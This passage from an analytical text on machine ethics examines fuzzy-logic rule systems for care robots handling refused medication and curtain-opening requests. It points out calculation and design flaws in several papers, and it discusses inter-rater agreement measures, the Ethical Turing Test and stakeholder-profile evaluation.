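The 2026 version adds checks that every principle has at least one rule and that two rules with incompatible principles never apply at the same time. Dyoub and Lisi treat autonomy and nonmaleficence as incompatible and report no conflict between them. However, their check starts with exactly one label for severity and one for mental state, each either true or false, whereas in use neighbouring labels are often partly true at the same time.

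For the patient with a severity of 7, the risk is both medium and high to some degree. The rule for trying again later carries the autonomy label, the rule for trying again now carries the nonmaleficence label, and both apply. This is a conflict under Dyoub and Lisi's definition, which requires only that the conditions of both rules have degrees above zero. Fuzzy sets are meant to overlap, so this isn't really a mistake in the rules. A check with true-or-false labels misses these conflicts, but a check with real degrees would report one for many borderline patients.

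The net also can't show that a curve is wrong. If the designer moved the start of "high severity" from 5.5 to 1, the diagram would have the same circles, bars and arrows.

It also can't show that the ethics is wrong. The 2024 version, which had five labels for each factor, rated a patient with high severity as very high risk if her mental state was average, only high risk if it was bad, and very high risk again if it was very bad. It is hard to think of a reason for that dip, but it isn't one of the four kinds of error. The later version, with three labels, doesn't have the dip.

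The structural check also did not reveal that the rules left out a factor, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi found this omission only by comparing their rules with a reference model prepared with experts.

In MedEthEx's case 1, the ethicists' verdict was to accept the religious patient's refusal. Under the six rules, however, his high severity and good mental state make the risk medium, so the robot tries again later. No patient whose severity is fully "high" can have a refusal accepted under these rules, because the factors don't include whether the refusal is fully autonomous. A Petri net can't detect this problem, since the rules are complete and consistent.

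### Fuzzy meanings for a robot's social rules

A fuzzy set can also define a single vague word inside an otherwise ordinary rule. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply this idea to SLEEC rules, which Townsend and colleagues proposed for autonomous systems. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. One such rule covers a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains:

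1. If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
2. Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed.
3. Otherwise, open them.

The original wording used "unless" twice. Logicians can read "unless" in more than one way, so Assadi and Inverardi replaced the wording with this chain of conditions. Two vague expressions remain, "dressed" and "highly distressed".

For "dressed", the user gives each type of clothing a number. In the example, a dress gets 1, sleepwear 0.8, bottoms 0.5, tops 0.4, and items such as socks and hats 0.1. The robot adds up the numbers for what the user is wearing and compares the total with a threshold of 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers score 0.9, which counts as dressed. Several pairs of socks count only once.

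Assadi and Inverardi call these numbers *possibilities* and contrast them with probabilities. In winter, the user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but a sundress makes her fully dressed, while wearing only socks hardly counts as being dressed. This is the same as the distinction between fit and probability.

The procedure is flawed because it skips any value it has already added. If a user gave both tops and bottoms 0.5, a shirt and trousers together would score only 0.5, and the robot would treat her as undressed. A formula elsewhere in the paper adds the categories separately and would give the sensible total of 1.

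The robot rates "highly distressed" using the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each input has three labels, so there are 81 combinations, and each combination needs a rule that rates distress as low, medium or high. (Assadi and Inverardi arrive at 243 by also counting the three possible conclusions.) These levels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot averages the values the rules give, weighting each rule by how well the user's readings fit it.

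In the example, the average is 0.635. The threshold for high distress is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi justify the threshold by saying that scores above 0.6 mostly reflect high distress. But the midpoint between medium (0.5) and high (0.8) is 0.65. If only rules for those two levels apply, a score of 0.635 means that medium distress has 55% of the weight and high distress 45%. With a threshold at the midpoint, the robot would leave the curtains closed.

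Assadi and Inverardi present this as a way to balance privacy against the user's wishes and health. But the balancing is limited because the robot turns both degrees into yes-or-no answers before comparing them. A user who just misses the threshold for being dressed gets the same treatment as one who is naked, and the robot's rules don't account for whether a little more distress would justify a little less privacy. Fuzzy logic makes the terms more precise, but the robot still decides by a fixed order of priority.

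### Setting the curves and certainty factors by hand

All these systems rely on numbers that somebody chose. Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi (2025), in *ff4ERA*, show how many choices a slightly larger system needs. They return to the patient who refuses her medicine and consider three risks instead of one. Each risk gets a score equal to its level multiplied by a certainty factor and a weight:

| Risk | Level (%) | Certainty factor | Weight | Score |
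|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

Physical harm comes out far ahead, so the paper recommends giving it priority.

The weights come from comparing the risks in pairs. A single hypothetical expert judged physical harm 3 times as important as autonomy, autonomy 3 times as important as trust, and physical harm 5 times as important as trust. Perfectly consistent answers would have made the last figure 3 × 3 = 9. The paper measures this inconsistency as 0.69, far above the usual limit of 0.10, and concludes that the expert may need to revise the answers. The 0.69 is an arithmetic mistake. The paper's own weights give about 0.12, and the standard method of deriving weights gives 0.03, well below the limit.

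Multiplying by the certainty factor causes a more serious problem. For autonomy, the 0.648 measures confidence that the violation is *low*. If the experts became completely certain of this, the score would rise from 4.57 to 7.05, making the autonomy risk look worse because they were surer it was small. For physical harm, a grave danger supported by weak evidence gets a low score, even though weak evidence might be a reason to investigate. The score combines severity with certainty, and a reader can't separate the two from the result.

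The curves also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. One of the paper's own requirements is that the risk score should rise when any factor rises, but the score for physical harm first falls as severity increases. Recalculating from the printed curves, with the other readings unchanged, gives these risk levels:

| Severity | Risk of physical harm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 69% |
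| 8 | 82.5% |

The patient's high temperature already triggers the rule for high risk. At a severity of 4, the rule for medium risk also starts to apply and pulls the centre of gravity towards the middle, so the system rates a sicker patient as less at risk. The paper calls this an expected effect of overlapping curves and suggests narrowing the "medium" curve, among other repairs. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, so an expert who reviewed only the rules would probably miss the problem.

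The last figure in the table also differs from the 78% that the paper reports for a severity of 8. The paper gives that severity a membership degree of 0.15 in "medium", but its "medium" curve reaches 0 at 7. Slips like this are easy to make and hard to spot, because 0.15 looks as plausible as any other degree.

Designers sometimes adjust the numbers to get the answer they want. In one test of the 2026 system, experts expected support for accepting a refusal to exceed 0.70, but it came out at 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising a rule's certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9, which would bring the result to 0.72. This may improve the system's behaviour, but it doesn't reflect greater certainty about the rule. After enough adjustments of this kind, it would be more honest to call the certainty factors weights fitted to verdicts.

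Fuzzy logic also still needs a good rating to start from. If the doctor had rated the patient's severity as 6 instead of 7, the same curves would make it "high" to degree 0.2 instead of 0.6. Using a straight slope between 5.5 and 8 also assumes that the steps on the doctor's scale are evenly spaced, the same assumption that caused trouble for weighted sums.

GenEth learns its rules from ethicists' verdicts, but experts write the rules and set the curves and certainty factors in the fuzzy system as Dyoub and Lisi described it in February 2026. Dyoub and Lisi plan to extract rules from data later, and they acknowledge that the number of rules may grow quickly. With three labels per factor, two factors give nine combinations, as in the risk table. Four factors give 81 and six give 729, far too many for a panel of experts to discuss one by one.

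## Checking ratings and rules against expert judgement

Experts can check three things in a system that works from degrees: the ratings, the rule that combines them, and the verdicts on new cases. Most evaluations check only the verdicts, which are the easiest to ask about because an ethicist can read a description and pick an action without learning the scale or the rule. But a verdict can be right even when a rating is wrong, because the mistake may be too small to change the verdict, or a mistake in the rule may cancel it out.

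### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether their conversation could pass for a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to evaluate GenEth. In their Ethical Turing Test, ethicists and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists'. Anderson and Anderson don't specify how many that is.

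The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the program's.

This figure is limited evidence of how well the principles generalise, because 17 of the 28 questions were cases from which GenEth had learned them. Those questions tested only whether other ethicists shared the verdicts it was trained on. In the driving domain, six of the eight questions were training cases. The two new ones concerned a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle behind. Agreement on the 11 new questions would be the best measure of generalisation, but Anderson and Anderson don't give a separate percentage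 for them.

One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question, so no question had more than two dissenters. All five agreed with it on 17 questions. The 17 dissenting answers therefore fell on the other 11, with one dissenter on five questions and two on six. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the other four must have split evenly on those six questions. Without that ethicist's vote, the program's answer would have had no majority on six of the 28 questions.

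The program always gave the majority's answer, so no other set of answers could have scored higher than 88% with these five ethicists. The remaining 12% therefore measures how much they disagreed with each other. Anderson and Anderson expected that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result. It might, but if a question mentions "severe harm", the ethicist no longer has to judge how severe the harm is. Such a question tests only the rule, so someone would still have to check the ratings separately.

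Nobody asked the ethicists to confirm a degree. This matters for the mildly speeding driver, because the program needs numbers before it can answer, and "mildly" could mean several. Suppose that taking over scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver in control scores +1, as in the training cases. GenEth's driving principle then gives a different result for each plausible pair of ratings on the duty to keep to the speed limit:

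| Leave control | Take over | What the principle prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Leave control |
| −1 | 0 | Each action to the other |
| −1 | +1 | Take over |

When an ethicist disagreed with the program's answer, the test didn't show whether they objected to the principle or only to the rating. Agreement can also hide a bad rating. Any ethicist who chose to take over from the driver about to hit a pedestrian agreed with the program without seeing its suspiciously low rating for the harm.

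### Agreement on the ratings

A direct check is to have two people rate the same cases separately, without seeing the verdicts, and compare their ratings. The percentage of identical ratings is a poor measure of agreement because it treats small disagreements like large ones and includes agreement that would have happened by chance.

*Weighted kappa* deals with both problems. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, recommend it for ordered scales with at least three levels. For yes-or-no ratings they recommend the plain version, Cohen's kappa. The weighted version is

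weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With *linear* weights, disagreement is the average number of steps between the two ratings, so a gap of one step counts half as much as a gap of two.

Suppose two raters judge the harm at stake for 20 patients. These numbers are invented:

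| | B: none | B: some | B: severe | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A: some | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| A: severe | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total for B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 14 patients and are one step apart on six, so the observed disagreement is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 steps.

The chance figure is the average gap expected if each rater gave the same number of each rating, but at random. Rater A says "none" for 8 of 20 patients and rater B says "severe" for 5 of 20, so this pair of ratings, which are two steps apart, would occur in 8/20 × 5/20 = 10% of cases and add 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 steps to the average. Adding up all the combinations gives 0.82 steps, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.82 = 0.63.

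Now suppose the raters still agreed on the same 14 patients, but each of the other six got "none" from one rater and "severe" from the other, three in each direction. Cohen's kappa hardly changes, while weighted kappa drops by almost half:

| Six disagreements of | Identical ratings | Average gap | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Two steps | 70% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

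The result depends on the weights. *Quadratic* weights, which square the number of steps, would raise the 0.63 to 0.74. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists used a five-point scale, and the same ratings gave 0.58 with linear weights, reported as "moderate" agreement, and 0.74 with quadratic weights, reported as "substantial". *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* warns against using one set of labels for different weights, and cites a recommendation to use linear weights when reporting a single figure. A team should choose its weights before it sees the ratings.

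Kappa can also be low when raters agree about nearly everything. Suppose two raters both say "some harm" for 18 of 20 patients, and each says "none" for a different one of the other two. They agree 90% of the time, but because both say "some harm" so often, chance alone would produce slightly more agreement than that, and kappa is −0.05. The raters may be competent, but a set of nearly identical cases can't show whether they can tell the levels apart. The test cases should therefore cover the whole scale, and the report should give the average gap as well as kappa.

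A table of two raters' answers shows the direction of their disagreements, which kappa leaves out. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) analyses the ratings of experts who classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts agreed on 23 recordings and were one step apart on the other ten. In all ten, the second expert gave the more worrying classification. If raters of harm differed this consistently, it would probably be because they drew the lines between levels in different places, and clearer anchors might fix the problem. Disagreements in both directions would suggest that the case descriptions were ambiguous or the raters careless.

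Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Two raters with the same training may overlook the same things, and Li and colleagues point out that raters who influence each other inflate the measured agreement.

### Which rating errors change the verdict

Linear weights give the step from no harm to some harm the same weight as the step from some harm to severe harm. Vanbelle and colleagues note that any distance between ordered categories is arbitrary, so a designer may prefer to check how much each step affects the advice. MedEthEx has only 18 cases, so one can check all of them by moving each rating one step in turn, applying the rule again and seeing whether the verdict changes.

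For harm and benefit, the ratings of both actions move together. For autonomy, only the rating for accepting the refusal moves.

| Error | Cases where it can happen | Verdicts it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful refusal rated fully autonomous (+1 to +2) | 9 | 7 |
| No harm rated as some harm (0 to 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Some harm rated as severe (1 to 2) | 6 | 0 |
| No benefit rated as a small benefit (0 to 1) | 6 | 0 |
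| Small benefit rated as large (1 to 2) | 6 | 1 |

Errors in the opposite direction change just as many verdicts. The autonomy error changes the advice for every patient whose refusal is doubtful and whom the doctor should talk to again. It doesn't change the advice for the other two patients with doubtful refusals, who have no harm and at most a small benefit at stake, because the doctor should accept their refusals anyway.

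Most of the rating effort should therefore go into deciding whether a refusal is fully autonomous. If only one rating can get a second opinion, it should be this one. The next most important distinction is between no harm and some harm, followed by the one between a small and a large benefit. Whether a harm is "some" or "severe" makes no difference to the advice under this rule. Half of the disagreements in the invented ratings above are of this kind, and they lower kappa without affecting anyone's treatment. A program could also request the autonomy rating first and stop if the refusal is fully autonomous, since no rating of harm or benefit could then change the advice.

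Two rating errors can change the same number of verdicts but differ in how much harm they do. If a doctor wrongly treats a confused patient's refusal as fully autonomous, the patient may die of something treatable. The opposite mistake leads to one more conversation that the patient didn't want. This is a reason to require better evidence for a rating of +2 than for +1.

Some rating mistakes can be detected because they make the rules contradict each other. Suppose the refusal is doubtful and neither harm nor benefit is at stake, but a rater gives trying again +1 on nonmaleficence and forgets to give accepting −1. MedEthEx's harm clause then favours trying again, while its low-stakes clause favours accepting. This contradiction would alert someone to the mistake. If the rater had got both numbers wrong, MedEthEx would have given a clear but mistaken recommendation.

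This check weights all 18 cases equally, although some will be much more common in a clinic than others. It also starts from the rule as given, so it can't show whether the difference between some harm and severe harm should be irrelevant. But a designer can use it to find questions for an ethicist, who may find it hard to assess four clauses of minimum differentials but easy to say whether two patients who differ only in the severity of the harm should get the same advice.

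Other systems need their own version of this check. The noise experiments on estimated weights added errors to the verdicts but not to the facts of each case. Dyoub and Lisi list as future work a test of how their fuzzy system responds to errors in its inputs, curves and certainty factors.

### When the experts disagree

Anderson and Anderson claim that GenEth reveals whether ethicists differ over features, degrees or weights. Case 2 of MedEthEx, in which a patient who believes false rumours refuses medicine for a virus, illustrates this. Suppose one ethicist would accept his refusal and another would try again to persuade him. If only the second counts fever and aching as harm, they differ over features, and a clearer definition of harm might settle the matter. If they agree that benefit is the only issue but one rates it 1 and the other 2, they differ over degree, and evidence about the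 medicine could help. If all their ratings match, they differ over weight, and no further facts about the patient will resolve the disagreement.

This is a good reason to collect ratings from every expert, not just the one who trains the program. The Ethical Turing Test recorded only which actions the ethicists chose, so nobody can say what divided them on the six questions with two dissenters.

Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions about which there is genuine disagreement. Critics of machine ethics doubt that this leaves machines much to decide. They ask how anyone could tell a good robot from a bad one when people disagree about what is right. In their example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Bringing it respects the person's wishes but may harm their health.

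The Andersons answer these critics in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen et al., 2019), a joint paper by eight researchers. They call it unfair to reject the whole field because of a few extreme dilemmas. They say an eldercare robot makes ethical choices all day, such as whether to charge its battery or offer help, though many people assume that every ethical dilemma is a matter of life and death. In the wine case, the patient's doctor might have told the robot to contact her if the patient has more than a set number of drinks within a set time. The robot would then call the doctor instead of bringing the glass.

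This is a sensible way to run a care robot, but it leaves the difficult decision, how much drinking is too much, to the doctor. Everyday dilemmas can also be contentious. Erica Neely, another of the eight, thinks a robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, while a care robot should probably refuse. She adds that patients have a right to refuse treatment, and that in palliative care a patient's comfort may matter more than the damage to their health.

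The results of the Ethical Turing Test support the same conclusion. Treatment refusal was the most contested of its four domains, although Anderson and colleagues had chosen medical ethics in 2006 partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there than in other applied fields. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine. That is reasonable for a robot that acts alone, but MedEthEx was an advisory system for this same decision.

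Their rule also needs a definition of disagreement. Anderson and Anderson count a majority as a consensus, so all 28 questions qualify. Requiring four of the five ethicists to agree would exclude six questions, and requiring all five to agree would exclude 11. An autonomous machine would need to recognise cases where ethicists disagree, and a person would have to be available to take over.

Other contributors to the joint paper propose alternatives to expert consensus. Alejandro Rosas would program self-driving cars to follow the law in dilemmas where people's moral views conflict. Adam Poulsen would let a care robot adapt to each user's own values within fixed safety limits.

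### Scoring a decision against several stakeholders

In 2025, Dyoub and Lisi compared their fuzzy system with a single reference model, acknowledging that clear standards for evaluating a moral machine are hard to set. In 2026 they replaced that model with three profiles, because a defensible decision can count as an error under a single standard. The profiles represent a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Each has its own rules, order of priority for the moral principles, and minimum score for a decision.

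| Profile | Order of principles | Try again now if the risk is | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence | Above 80% | 0.75 |
| Clinician | Nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy | 60% or more | 0.85 |
| Ethics board | Beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy | Above 70% | 0.80 |

All three would accept the refusal if the risk is below 50%. If the risk is between 50% and the level at which each would try again immediately, they would try again later.

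A decision gets two scores for each profile. The first, *action similarity*, compares the system's support for each action with the support that the profile prescribes:

action similarity = sum of (system's support × profile's support) ÷ highest single support in either list

A profile normally assigns 1 to the action it prescribes and 0 to the others, so the formula reduces to the system's support for the prescribed action.

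The second score, *principle-order consistency*, is the share of pairs of principles that the system's principle scores put in the same order as the profile's priorities. Three principles make three pairs, and a tie counts as consistent.

In the paper's example, the risk is 63.1% and the system recommends trying again now. This decision fails the check against all three profiles. The clinician's profile prescribes the same action, but the system's support for it is 0.81, just below the required 0.85. The other two profiles prescribe trying again later, which has support of only 0.49.

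In response, Dyoub and Lisi propose raising the certainty factor from 0.9 to 0.95 for the rule that leads to trying again now, and from 0.7 to 0.9 for the rule that leads to trying again later. If support rises in proportion, as their formula for applying a rule implies, the clinician's score becomes 0.855, which is high enough. The other two scores rise only to 0.63, but the decision needs just one profile to score high enough, so it now passes. But because they used this case to adjust the system, passing it is no better evidence than GenEth's success on its training questions.

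Another flaw in the action score is that it ignores how much support the system gives to the other actions. Suppose the support is 0.95 for trying again now and 0.90 for trying again later, so the robot tries again now. At a risk of 63.1%, the ethics board's profile prescribes trying again later, but it still gives the robot's decision a score of 0.90, well above the profile's minimum. Comparing the action the profile prescribes with the one the robot takes would prevent this.

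The second score also has problems. Nonmaleficence and beneficence always tie when the robot tries again now. Ties count as correct, so this action gets full marks on both the clinician's profile and the ethics board's, even though they rank the two principles in opposite orders. It gets one out of three on the patient advocate's profile, because autonomy should come first but scores 0. Trying again now can therefore never pass on that profile, even at a risk of 90%, where the profile prescribes it.

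Dyoub and Lisi call the system valid if, for every possible input, its decision passes on at least one profile. Adding a profile can make a failing decision pass but never the reverse, so it can only make the test easier. Suppose a bad decision had a 20% chance of passing on each profile, independently of the others. It would pass the test 49% of the time with three profiles and 89% of the time with ten.

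Decisions for different patients can also satisfy different profiles. If the robot tried again immediately with a patient at 64% risk but waited with one at 66%, the first decision would fit the clinician's profile and the second would fit the other two. Both decisions could pass, even though no single profile allows a less urgent response to the greater risk.

Dyoub and Lisi's profiles are more useful for finding out where stakeholders disagree. Here are the actions they prescribe at each level of risk:

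| Risk | Patient advocate | Clinician | Ethics board | Fits at least one | Fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 50% to 60% | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later |
| 60% to 70% | Later | Now | Later | Later or now | None |
| 70% to 80% | Later | Now | Now | Later or now | None |
| Above 80% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |

The three profiles disagree only between 60% and 80%. A robot could act alone outside this range and call a person within it, which would apply the Andersons' rule about disagreement. Requiring all profiles to agree has the opposite weakness, because each new profile can only make passing harder, and a single extreme one could stop the robot from ever acting alone. Under either rule, whoever chooses the profiles strongly influences the result. Dyoub and Lisi plan to involve patients, clinicians, ethicists,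 engineers and regulators in writing the profiles, and to compare the system's decisions with those of expert panels on realistic cases.
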